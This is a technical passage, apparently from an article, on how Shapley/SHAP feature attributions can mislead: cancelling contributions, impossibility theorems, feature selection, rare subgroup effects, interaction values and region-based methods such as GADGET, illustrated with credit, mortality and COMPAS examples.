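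| Order in which the features become known | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | 1.1 − 0 = 1.1 | −1.0 − 1.1 = −2.1 |
| $b$, then $a$ | −1.0 − 0 = −1.0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 0.05 | −1.05 |

If $a$ were −1, the same applicant would score −1.1 + 2.1 = +1.0, and the bank would approve. Yet judging by the attributions, the refusal was due to $b$ and $a$ hardly mattered. The attribution to $a$ is only 0.05 because it is the sum of two contributions with opposite signs, each at least twenty times as large in magnitude. If the first weight were 1.05 instead of 1.1, the attribution would be exactly zero, and changing $a$ would still reverse the decision.

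The figures are exact, so estimation error doesn't explain this result. The choice of value function doesn't explain it either, because the features are independent and the conditional and interventional versions therefore agree. The result is also consistent with the dummy axiom, which guarantees that an unused feature gets zero attribution but not that a feature with zero attribution is unused.

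In this example, the global summary is less misleading than the individual attribution. Applicants with $b = 1$ have attributions of 2.15 or −2.15 for $a$, which brings the mean absolute attribution of $a$ to 1.1, slightly more than the 1.05 for $b$. The chart therefore shows that $a$ matters, but not that half of the applicants have an attribution of almost zero for $a$ even though changing it would reverse their decision.

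### What a decision depends on

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared exact Shapley attributions with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if holding them at the person's values guarantees that decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature breaks this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal group of features whose change can reverse the decision. In the credit example, neither $a$ nor $b$ alone guarantees the refusal, so the only minimal sufficient set contains both, and both are relevant.

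Their models output yes or no, and all combinations of feature values are equally common. One small model can be read as a loan rule that approves employees if they have a regular salary and self-employed applicants if they have sound business accounts. The table gives the attributions for two employees who also have sound accounts from a side business.

| | Employee with a regular salary: approved | Employee without a regular salary: refused |
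|---|---|---|
| Employment status | 0 (relevant) | −0.25 (relevant) |
| Regular salary | 0.375 (relevant) | −0.375 (relevant) |
| Sound accounts | 0.125 (relevant) | 0.125 (irrelevant) |

For the approved employee, being an employee and having a regular salary together guarantee approval, and neither does so alone. Employment status is therefore relevant, but its attribution is zero. It contributes +¼ if it becomes known just after the salary, −¼ if it becomes known just after the accounts, and nothing if it becomes known first or last. For the refused employee, the rule does not use the accounts, but their attribution is 0.125.

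In a second paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any odd number of features from three upwards, there is a model and a person for whom a relevant feature has an attribution of zero. They take any yes-or-no model, make a copy that uses its own separate features, and add one feature that selects which of the two to apply. For a person with the same values in both sets of features, the selecting feature's contributions cancel in pairs, so its attribution is zero.

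They also prove that, for any number of features from four up, an irrelevant feature can have the largest attribution. Their four-feature example could be a benefits office's rule that refers a claim to a caseworker if it arrived online and exactly one of three documents is missing. The rule doesn't refer an online claim with all three documents. The documents alone guarantee this, so the online channel is irrelevant. But the channel has an attribution of 0.17, and each document has −0.12. The channel's attribution is positive because, while it is unknown whether some document is missing, learning that the claim arrived online raises the chance of a referral.

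These theorems prove that such cases exist but give little information about how common they are. Of the roughly 4.3 billion possible yes-or-no models with five features, at least 14 are proven to have a relevant feature with a zero attribution. The researchers who proved these minimums call them loose, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports far higher percentages than their first paper did. Even so, a count over all possible logical functions is weak evidence about the models that banks and hospitals train.

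### Objections and a different value function

NeurIPS rejected the second paper in 2023, but *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of a companion paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). Critics could object that the results concern only one of several definitions of Shapley attributions. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* replies that the definition it uses is the well-established one. It adds that the attributions also fail to match the information from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the model's answer.

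A more basic objection is that relevance and attribution measure different things. Relevance concerns what would guarantee this particular decision, whereas an attribution also depends on how the model treats other people. The 0.125 for sound accounts is correct as an attribution, because sound accounts improve an applicant's chances until we learn that the applicant is an employee. The examples therefore refute a common reading of the attributions rather than the attributions themselves. In that reading, zero means that a feature played no part in this decision, and the largest number marks the main reason for it.

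The critics have since narrowed their claim. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of value function and keeps the Shapley formula. Its new value function $v(S)$ is 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise, similar to the voting games that Shapley and Martin Shubik studied in 1954. For the approved employee, the salary then has an attribution of ⅔ and the other two features ⅙ each. For the refused employee, employment status and salary have ½ each and the accounts have zero. In the benefits example, each document has ⅓ and the online channel has zero.

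Contributions can't cancel in this game, because learning another feature never removes a guarantee. If a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, adding it to the rest of that set raises $v$ from 0 to 1, so its attribution is positive. If it belongs to none, any sufficient set that contains it is still sufficient without it, so its attribution is zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a feature's score to be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. According to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), changes to the existing software can remove some of the known problems with almost no loss of speed.

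The new scores have drawbacks for an auditor. A guarantee must hold for every combination of values, even those no real person has, and a single exception among a million breaks it. A feature can therefore count as relevant because of a case that will never arise. The scores also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so they don't measure how far a feature moved an applicant's risk score.

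### What one attribution reveals about a change

Applicants often want to know whether a higher or lower value of some feature would improve their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines how well anyone can answer this from the feature's attribution alone. Its results cover every attribution method that satisfies efficiency, which the paper calls completeness, and a form of linearity. This form of linearity requires that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution is the same as in a model containing only that feature's effect. Interventional Shapley attributions and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

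Imagine a user who must decide between two descriptions of the model near one person, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. The user may apply any rule that turns the attribution into a verdict, including a rule with an element of chance. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right among all the models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is its lowest probability among those that fit the second. The main theorem states that

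$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves ½ for each, which is already on this limit. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

The proof relies on models that use only the feature in question. For such a model, the two properties require the attribution to equal the person's score minus the average score. Suppose the feature is income and an applicant scores 60. We can leave the model unchanged for incomes close to the applicant's and change it elsewhere until the average score is also 60. The attribution is then zero, whether the score near the applicant's income rises steeply, falls steeply or stays flat. We can produce any other attribution by choosing a different average.

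The theorem requires that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true, and that the class of possible models be flexible enough to allow the reshaping. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not. If an auditor knows that a model is linear, an income attribution of +10 for someone with above-average income does show that the score rises with income.

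The theorem covers the worst case, and training may rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages over very simple models. One example is the family $f(x) = cx^2 - x$, with $c$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a person with $x = 1$ and reference data with a mean of 0 and a mean square of ¾, the attribution is $c/4 - 1$ and the slope is $2c - 1$. These have opposite signs when $c$ is between ½ and 4, which happens 31% of the time. In their general result for models of this type, the error rate is between 25% and 50%.

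They also ran experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and computed attributions for 20 test cases. They then moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. Shapley attributions and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether a higher or lower value would raise the output, and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope, could do better. The test suits these methods because it concerns nearby changes, but the results were similar for changes of up to half the range. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

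People make this mistake in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a comparison of death rates between treatment groups. They recommend testing a feature directly, by changing it and running the model again. For the applicant with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, one extra run shows that changing $a$ reverses the decision.

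The theorem concerns one attribution for one person, but an auditor usually has thousands, which together contain more information. For example, if a model uses only income, a plot of everyone's attributions against their incomes reproduces the model's whole curve, shifted by the average score. Even so, an attribution of zero for every person in the data does not prove that the model ignores the feature.

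### Dropping the features with the shortest bars

Analysts rely on that conclusion when they use attributions to select features. *RoSHAP* (2026) describes the usual practice as ranking features by mean absolute attribution and keeping only the top of the list. *MinShap* (2026) points out that users set the cut-off themselves and that these methods generally lack formal statistical guarantees. Some newer methods choose the cut-off more carefully, but they require repeated retraining or artificial data drawn from conditional distributions.

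Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected examples from the scientific literature of researchers using global Shapley importance to select features. One group picked 20 of 48 medical variables for predicting physiological age, and another picked 4 of 32 variables from a wastewater plant. A study of brain images and alcohol misuse kept the features whose importance was at least twice the average. Most of these researchers were choosing features to examine more closely, and few deleted the rest.

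A bar can also be short because duplicate features share the credit, as the fever and thermometer columns did. Suppose a model spreads its weight evenly over ten columns of a credit file that always agree. An analyst could drop any nine of them and retrain the model without losing anything, but a cut-off that removes all ten loses everything they contain. *MinShap* makes the related point that Shapley values measure a feature's average contribution, whereas feature selection depends on what the feature adds once the others are known.

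### Zero for every real person

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the simplest version of the problem, which is whether a fixed model's output depends on the feature. By their definition, an analyst can discard a feature over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that differ only in that feature get the same output. They found that a feature can fail this test even if its interventional attribution is zero for every person in the data.

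Their main example has two features, and all the data lie on a ring. The model's output clearly varies with the first feature on the ring, but that feature's attribution is zero at every point there. They found the example by computer. Because attributions are linear in the model's outputs, they could divide the plane into a grid, require zero attribution in every cell that contains data, and search for the outputs that differed most between two cells in the same row.

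Suppose a model predicts risk from income and age, and the data contain four equally common kinds of people. In the nine-cell table, the scores in brackets are for combinations of income and age that nobody in the data has.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | (20) | 50 | (80) |
| Middle-aged | 60 | (50) | 40 |
| Old | (20) | 50 | (80) |

Among real people, income completely determines the score, which is 60 for a low income, 50 for a middle one and 40 for a high one, so age adds nothing. The average score is 50.

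A middle-aged person with a low income scores 60. When only the income is known, the interventional value function draws the age from the data, where a quarter of people are young, half are middle-aged and a quarter are old. The value is ¼ × 20 + ½ × 60 + ¼ × 20 = 40. When only the age is known, the value is 50. Income therefore contributes 40 − 50 = −10 if it becomes known first and 60 − 50 = +10 if it becomes known second. Its attribution is the average of the two, which is zero, and age receives all 10 points.

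The same cancellation occurs for the middle-aged person with a high income, and the other two kinds of people have zero attributions for both features. In the bar chart, income has a bar of length 0 and age a bar of length 5. An analyst who followed the chart would discard income, the only feature that matters, and keep age, which could be removed. The conditional value function, which uses only combinations that occur, correctly assigns all the credit to income.

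The error comes from the scores of 20 and 80, which no real person receives and which are exactly the values that make the contributions cancel. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact zero this way, though partial cancellation is more plausible. Someone could also make the contributions cancel deliberately, much like the models built to look fair in SHAP output.

### Shuffling the columns

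Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by computing attributions for the unreal combinations as well. They use the extended distribution, which draws each feature from its own distribution, independently of the others. In the example, it covers all nine cells. In their first theorem, they prove that a feature's attribution is zero at every combination the extended distribution can produce if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on that feature at any of them.

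To prove the harder direction, they write the attribution as a difference:

$$\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f$$

Here $A_i f$ is the weighted average of $v$ over the sets of known features that include feature $i$, and $B_i f$ is the same average over the sets that leave it out. $B_i f$ can't depend on the person's value of feature $i$, because none of its sets include that feature. If the attribution is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$, so $A_i f$ can't depend on that value either.

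The remaining step is to recover the model $f$ from $A_i f$. One term in $A_i f$ uses the set of all $d$ features, for which $v$ is the model's output, and this term has weight $1/d$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the other terms can never cancel it, so $A_i f$ determines $f$ uniquely. They also show that recovering $f$ can't introduce a dependence on feature $i$ that $A_i f$ lacks. When features are correlated, the result of averaging over one group of features and then another can depend on the order, and they use Lie algebra theory to handle this.

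Real attributions are rarely all zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1, and the mean absolute attribution of feature $i$ is at most $\varepsilon$ when both the explained cases and the reference data come from the extended distribution. Then there is a function $g$ that doesn't use feature $i$ and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^*\left[(f(X)-g(X))^2\right] \le d^2\varepsilon$$

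where $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over the extended distribution.

An analyst can apply this without changing the software. They shuffle each column of the data separately, which keeps every feature's values but breaks the links between features, and then use the shuffled table both as the cases to explain and as the reference data. A third theorem extends the guarantee to KernelSHAP, a popular program that estimates attributions by regression, even if its estimates are far from the true Shapley values. The bound becomes $d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ measures how far the program's results are from those it would give with unlimited data. The version published at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2025 contains the same claims as the preprint.

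In the nine-cell example, shuffling gives income a mean absolute attribution of 5, so the false zero disappears. Age also gets 5, although it makes no difference to any real person. Shuffling protects against discarding a feature that the model uses, but it doesn't identify which features are unnecessary for real people.

### How small is small enough?

For a model with 20 features and a mean absolute attribution of 0.01, the bound is 20² × 0.01 = 4. This bound is uninformative, because the squared difference between two scores from 0 to 1 is never more than 1. Even a function that ignores every feature and gives everyone a score of ½ has a mean squared difference from the model of at most 0.25. With 20 features, the bound falls below 0.25 only if the mean absolute attribution is under 0.000625. To guarantee a typical difference of no more than 10 percentage points, the mean absolute attribution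 would have to be at most 0.000025.

Part of the looseness comes from the last step of the proof. Before that step, the bound is $d^2$ times the mean squared attribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then replace the squares with absolute values, which are never smaller because no attribution exceeds 1 in size. An analyst can skip this replacement and use the root mean square $R_i$ from the shuffled data. If all the attributions have size 0.01, the bound is 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04, or a typical difference of 20 percentage points. If instead a tenth of the attributions have size 0.1 and the rest are zero, the mean absolute attribution is still 0.01, but the bound is 0.4 and again uninformative.

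The factor $d^2$ is also larger than most models need. In the extended distribution the features are independent, so we can use the variances $\sigma_S^2$ of the separate effects, as for the Shapley effects. An attribution contains a share of $1/|S|$ of each effect that involves feature $i$, whereas discarding the feature loses those effects entirely. Since $|S|$ is at most $d$,

$$\sum_{S\ni i}\sigma_S^2 \;\le\; d^2\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|^2} \;=\; d^2R_i^2$$

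The left side is the smallest possible mean squared difference between the model and a function that doesn't use feature $i$. The full factor of $d^2$ is needed only if all the features interact at once. A model that adds up trees with at most three splits on any path has no interactions among more than three features, so the factor can be 9 instead of 400. If the attributions are of size 0.01, the typical difference is then at most 3 percentage points.

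### The guarantee applies to shuffled data

Even a tight bound describes an average over the shuffled table, so when the attribution is small, the differences may still be concentrated on real people. If the attribution is exactly zero at every possible combination, the model ignores the feature for every real person, since real people are among those combinations.

Suppose a model approves only applicants who tick all 20 boxes on a checklist, and half of real applicants tick every box while the other half tick none. In the shuffled table, each box is ticked independently with probability ½, so a fully ticked form appears about once in a million rows. The model therefore refuses almost every shuffled applicant, and each box has a mean absolute attribution of at most two in a million. The bound is then below 0.001, but this doesn't show that any one box can be dropped safely for real applicants,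 because a rule that refuses everyone satisfies the same guarantee and would turn away the half whom the model approves.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend attributions as a first choice for eliminating features, and say that better methods exist. They offer the shuffling as a correction for analysts who already use the bars this way. In the checklist example, if an auditor unticked one box for a real approved applicant and ran the model again, the approval would become a refusal.

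## Rare effects and subgroups that the average hides

A bar can be short even when every attribution is accurate and the data are real, because a feature may matter greatly to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Suppose a bank's model predicts the probability of default, and one of its features is a recent court judgment for debt. The size of this feature's attribution is 0.40 for 2% of applicants and 0.01 for everyone else. Its mean absolute attribution is

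$$0.02\times 0.40+0.98\times 0.01=0.0178$$

The length of the loan has an attribution of size 0.02 for every applicant, so the chart ranks it above the court judgment. Yet the judgment moves the predicted risk of one applicant in fifty by 40 percentage points, while the loan's length never moves anyone's by more than 2.

Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory, limits how many people can have a large attribution when the average is small. If $A_i$ is the mean absolute attribution, then for any size $t$

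$$\Pr\left(|\phi_i(X)|\ge t\right)\le \frac{A_i}{t}$$

If more than a share $A_i/t$ of people had attributions of size $t$ or more, they alone would push the average above $A_i$. With a bar of 0.01, up to 2% of people can have an attribution of size 0.5 or more. Among 100,000 applicants, that is 2,000 people whose predicted risk the feature moved by at least 50 percentage points. To rule out even one such person, the bar would have to be shorter than 0.000005. If the applicants also serve as the reference data, their positive and negative attributions balance, so with a bar of 0.01, at most 1,000 of them can have their risk raised by 50 points or more.

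The root mean square $R_i$ gives a tighter limit of $R_i^2/t^2$. If $R_i$ is 0.01, at most 40 of the 100,000 applicants can have an attribution of 0.5 or more.

The overall bar is also the average of the subgroups' bars, weighted by their size, so a subgroup that makes up a share $p$ of the population can have a bar up to $1/p$ times as long as the overall one. For a subgroup of 2%, the limit is 50 times.

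Rarity shortens a feature's bar. Suppose a yes-or-no feature adds $w$ to the score of everyone who has it, whatever their other features, and a share $p$ of people have it. Its attribution is $(1-p)w$ for those people and $-pw$ for the others, so its bar has length $2p(1-p)w$. If the feature is already rare and becomes half as common, the bar shrinks by nearly half, although the effect on each person who has it stays the same.

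### Blood pressure in the mortality models

Health data contain many effects of this kind. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues modeled deaths over twenty years and plotted each person's attribution for each of 14 features. Age affected nearly everyone's prediction, but systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority of people with high readings. Most of the medical measurements had a long tail of attributions on one side, because extreme values could raise the predicted risk of death considerably but no value lowered it by a similar amount.

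A larger model, trained on 79 features of 14,407 people, had the same pattern. As Lundberg and colleagues put it, there are many ways to die abnormally early but few ways to live abnormally long. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, an article from the University of Washington's Allen School, where they did the work, gives the example of high blood protein, which had little global importance but was extremely important to the predicted risk of some individuals.

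The effect of blood pressure also depended on age. A systolic pressure of 180 mmHg, which many people in the data had, raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that a high reading is less surprising in old age, and that high blood pressure may take years to cause fatal complications. A doctor who saw only the bar for blood pressure would not learn that its effect is concentrated in a minority of people, or that it is largest for the younger people in that minority.

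### Seven developers and four rankings

Okeson and colleagues tested whether developers would understand a model better if they saw other rankings alongside the usual one. In 2020 they interviewed ten developers from fields such as medicine, finance and retail, nine of whom had used SHAP. The developers used the usual ranking to check that the top features matched their expectations, choose features for closer study, or explain a model to colleagues. Some already knew that the average undervalues rare but influential features. One called such rankings "somewhat arbitrary" but still found them useful for checking that a model relied on reasonable features.

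Seven of the ten then took part in a second study, in sessions of about an hour. Four of them examined a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other three, who worked regularly with medical data, examined a mortality model. Each participant first saw the usual ranking together with plots of the individual attributions, then saw the same material with three more rankings:

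- the range, which is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attributions;
- the typical range, which is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of its attributions;
- the top-three frequency, which is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest attributions in size.

Feature rankings differed considerably depending on how the attributions were summarized. In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution and had a higher mean than weekly working hours (0.73 versus 0.43), but it was among the top three features for fewer people (20% versus 34%). In the mortality model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked high by typical range,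 so the large range of the red cell count may come from a few outliers.

When they saw only the usual ranking, most participants described the model in terms of its top few features. After seeing all four rankings, they became less sure of those descriptions. One said the new rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" on how important each feature was, and another no longer knew which ranking to trust. But three participants looked for features that ranked high on several lists, and one of them became more confident that age was important.

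Five of the seven used disagreements between the rankings to decide what to investigate. One of them found that outliers explained capital gain's high position in the usual ranking. Another participant looked into diastolic blood pressure because of the top-three ranking and found a group of patients with readings below 20, probably missing values or data-entry errors. Several worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in practice, and one said that people in industry might skip the extra ones under time pressure.

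The results are encouraging, but the study was small and every participant was an experienced user of such tools. Everyone also saw the usual ranking first, so some of their doubts may have come from looking at the model a second time or being asked the same questions twice, rather than from the new rankings.

### Why people with the same value get different attributions

Some of the spread in a feature's attributions comes from differences in the feature itself, as with the court judgment. The rest comes from interactions. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, use a formula that separates the two. Under the interventional value function, the attribution of feature $i$ is

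$$\phi_i(x)=g_i(x_i)+\frac12\sum_j g_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\frac13\sum_{j<k} g_{ijk}(x_i,x_j,x_k)+\dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the feature's main effect, $g_{ij}$ is its interaction with feature $j$, and $g_{ijk}$ is an interaction among three features. Two people with the same blood pressure have the same main effect, so any difference between their attributions for blood pressure comes from interactions. Shapley attributions divide each interaction equally among its features, so an interaction among many features adds less spread to each one's attributions than an equally large interaction between two.

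To show which features interact, Lundberg and colleagues defined SHAP interaction values, which divide each attribution into a main effect and a separate number for every other feature. For features $i$ and $j$, the interaction value is

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\left[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\right]$$

The bracket measures how much the contribution of $i$ changes when $j$ is already known. The 2 in the denominator splits this change between the two features. The main effect of $i$ is its attribution minus all its interaction values, $\Phi_{ii}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\Phi_{ij}$.

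For the patient with both fever and cough, the bracket is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, so the interaction value is 10. For the patient with only a fever, the bracket is 0 − 40 − 0 + 20 = −20, so the interaction value is −10. These values match the shares of the interaction found earlier and leave fever with a main effect of 20 for each patient.

In the 2018 mortality model, the interaction with age explained most of the differences between people with the same blood pressure. In the larger model, the ordinary attributions showed only that being male always raised the predicted risk. The interaction values showed that the gap between men and women was widest at about age 60. Lundberg and colleagues think heart disease in men could explain this.

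Interaction values are harder to summarise, because 79 features form 3,081 pairs, and they take longer to compute. For the kidney-disease data with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general-purpose sampling would need more than three years of processor time, although their algorithm for trees is much faster.

The separation is also incomplete when three or more features interact. Suppose a score rises by 60 points only if three facts are all true, and the reference case has none of them. For a person with all three, each fact has an attribution of 20. Each pair has an interaction value of 15, and each fact belongs to two pairs, so its main effect is 20 − 30 = −10. An auditor might conclude that each fact lowers the score on its own, when it actually has no effect without the other two.

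### Plots and other statistics

The most direct remedy is to plot every attribution. In a summary plot, each feature has a row and each person is a dot in that row, placed by attribution and coloured by the feature's value. A rare, large effect appears as a thin tail of dots. However, the software orders the rows by mean absolute attribution, so the tail may be far down a long chart. Okeson and colleagues' participants had such plots from the start, but these did not prevent overconfidence. The researchers also considered it too burdensome to compare plots for hundreds or thousands of features.

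A dependence plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. If people with the same value are spread out vertically, the feature interacts with others. Colouring the dots by a second feature can reveal the cause, as age did for blood pressure. But Herbinger and colleagues point out that the colours are hard to read when several features are involved.

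Other statistics are quicker to check than plots, but each can miss rare effects in a different way. To compare them, suppose the court judgment's attribution is +0.40 for 2% of applicants, +0.01 for 9% and −0.01 for the remaining 89%. Suppose also that the loan length's attribution is +0.02 for half of applicants and −0.02 for the other half.

| Statistic | Court judgment | Length of loan |
|---|---|---|
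| Mean absolute attribution | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Root mean square | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| Range | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1st to 99th percentile | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The range puts the court judgment far ahead, but it would do the same if only one applicant had a large attribution, perhaps because of a typing error. The spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles avoids this problem by ignoring the top and bottom 5%, but that also hides the 2% of applicants whom the judgment affects. The spread between the 1st and 99th percentiles would detect this group but miss one of 0.5%. An auditor who uses percentiles therefore has to decide in advance how small a group is worth finding.

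The top-three frequency ignores the size of attributions, so a feature that is third by a tiny margin counts as much as one that determines the decision, and a feature that is always fourth gets a frequency of zero. Rare effects also rank low, because a feature that matters for only 2% of people will usually be in the top three for about 2%. The frequency helps show that a long bar, such as capital gain's, depends on a minority, but it is a poor way to find features that have short bars because they matter for only a few people.

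### Grouping people by their attributions

An analyst can also group people whose predictions have similar explanations, instead of summarising one feature at a time. Lundberg and colleagues call this supervised clustering. They represent each person by a list of attributions and repeatedly merge the most similar people or groups. Since all attributions are in the units of the model's output, the analyst doesn't have to decide how many dollars of income equal a year of age. Differences in features that don't affect the model's output also have little influence on the groups.

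They applied this to 2,000 people in the census data and found distinct groups of people whose predicted incomes had similar reasons. In the mortality data, the groups included younger people with signs of inflammation and older people who were underweight, according to the Allen School. To test the method, they merged the groups step by step and measured how much of the variation in the model's output the groups explained. Groups based on Shapley attributions explained more than groups based on the Saabas method, for both the census data and a model of cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease. But this test measures whether the members of a group have similar scores, and people can have similar scores for different reasons.

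Amoukou and Brunel argue that attributions are a poor basis for grouping people, because a person's attributions also reflect parts of the model that don't apply to that person. In one of their test models, the output is $x_1+x_2$ if $x_6$ is zero or negative and $x_3+x_4$ otherwise. The features are independent and equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. For a person with a negative $x_6$, the model uses $x_1$ and ignores $x_3$. But $x_1$ gets an attribution of $\tfrac34x_1$ and $x_3$ gets $\tfrac14x_3$, because the Shapley calculation also counts the difference $x_3$ makes when $x_6$ is unknown. If $x_1$ is 0.1 and $x_3$ is 0.8, the attribution for $x_3$ is 0.2, which is larger than the 0.075 for $x_1$.

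Their alternative, R-LOCO, groups people by how much each feature improves their predictions. The analyst trains one model on all the features and then, for each feature, another model without it, and records how much worse each person's prediction becomes when that feature is missing. People with similar records form a group, and the group's average for a feature becomes that feature's importance for every member.

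Amoukou and Brunel compared the methods on three artificial models that switch between formulas. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the features in the formula that applied to a person, excluding the feature that controls the switch.

| Method | Linear formulas | Squares and roots | Products of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the correct groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
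| R-LOCO, grouping by feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Shapley attributions | 41% | 30% | 44% |

Shapley attributions score low partly because of the question Amoukou and Brunel chose, since an attribution also depends on how the model treats other people. But an auditor who wants to know which rule the model applied to a particular group needs an answer to that question.

They also grouped people by their Shapley attributions, averaged the attributions within each group, and measured how much performance fell when they set the most important features to zero. On a diabetes dataset, the group averages did no better than the individual attributions. This is limited evidence against Lundberg and colleagues' method, which was meant for finding groups and does not use the groups' averages.

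R-LOCO can also fail to find the groups. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that returns $x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ if it is negative. The squared errors are the same under both rules, so the method can't distinguish them. They propose also using the signed differences in the predictions, but this doesn't solve the problem. A person with a positive $x_1$ and $x_2=-0.5$ and a person with a negative $x_1$ and $x_2=0.5$ both get an output of −0.5. These two people have the same recorded numbers, signed and squared, although different rules apply to them.

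### Splitting the population into regions

Groups based on attributions or errors can be hard to describe in words. Herbinger and colleagues instead split the population by feature values, so that each group has a definition such as "over 32 with more than four previous offences". They call the loss of information in a global average aggregation bias, and their method, GADGET, tries to reduce it in these steps:

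1. For each feature, fit a curve of its average attribution at each value.
2. Measure how far individual attributions lie from the curve. Since people with the same value differ only through interactions, this distance measures interactions.
3. Try every possible split of the population, such as age below or above 32, with new curves on each side.
4. Keep the split that reduces the total squared distance most, then repeat within each part until further splits bring little improvement.

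In one test, the outcome rose with $x_1$ if $x_3$ was positive and fell with $x_1$ at the same rate otherwise. The average effect of $x_1$ was almost flat, which suggested that $x_1$ had no influence. GADGET split the data once, near $x_3 = 0$, which removed about 99% of the variation due to interactions.

Herbinger and colleagues also studied COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. They couldn't examine the system itself, so they trained a model to reproduce its risk categories for 3,373 defendants. On average, the model's predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. GADGET split the defendants into four regions, by age and then by number of previous offences, which removed 86% of the variation due to interactions. The differences by ethnicity and gender were larger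 in two of the regions: defendants over 32 with many previous offences, and younger defendants with few. This analysis used curves of the model's average prediction, but attributions gave similar results.

When GADGET uses Shapley attributions, it can miss interactions among three or more features, because each feature's attribution includes at most a third of each interaction's effect. In 30 repetitions of a test with such interactions, it found the necessary second level of splits for an XGBoost model only 10% of the time. Recalculating the attributions within each region after every split raised this to 87% but required much more computation. GADGET also made an unnecessary second split in 7 of 30 repetitions with a neural network and strongly correlated features.

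Splitting the data into regions can also produce too many regions to interpret, or split on features that don't interact. To prevent this, Herbinger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the outcomes and retrain the model to measure how much apparent interaction arises by chance. They keep only the features whose interactions exceed this level. For a spam filter with 57 features, this check and an earlier screening left 12 features to examine, in five regions.

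GADGET splits cases into regions based on interactions between features, so it can miss a rare effect. If a court judgment adds the same amount to every affected applicant's risk, for example, there is no interaction to split on. In the experiments with correlated features, each region also had to contain at least 40 of the 1,000 cases, so a smaller group could not have had its own region.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) chooses regions in which different explanation methods agree. One version compares a feature's contribution when it becomes known first with its contribution when it becomes known last. Only interactions can make the two differ. The paper's example includes the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $x_1$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. On its own, $x_1$ has an average effect of zero. Splitting by $x_2$ reveals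 an effect of $3x_1$ where $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $x_2 = -1$.

Regional bar charts, however, can hide a feature that the global chart shows. Across the whole population, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share the interaction equally, and each has a bar of about 1.2. If the analyst recalculates the attributions within each region, the bar for $x_1$ doubles to 2.4 and the bar for $x_2$ disappears, because everyone in a region has the same value of $x_2$. An auditor who saw only the regional charts could conclude that $x_2$ doesn't matter, although it determines whether $x_1$ raises or lowers the score. The definitions of the regions therefore have to appear alongside the charts.

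### Searching for subgroups directly

To compare subgroups, an auditor must decide which features define them. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) looks for groups in which a classifier performs unusually well or badly. It trains a second model to predict this performance, ranks the second model's features by mean absolute attribution, and uses the top ones to define subgroups. Because this ranking also averages across people, a characteristic that matters greatly for 1% of them may rank too low to define a subgroup.

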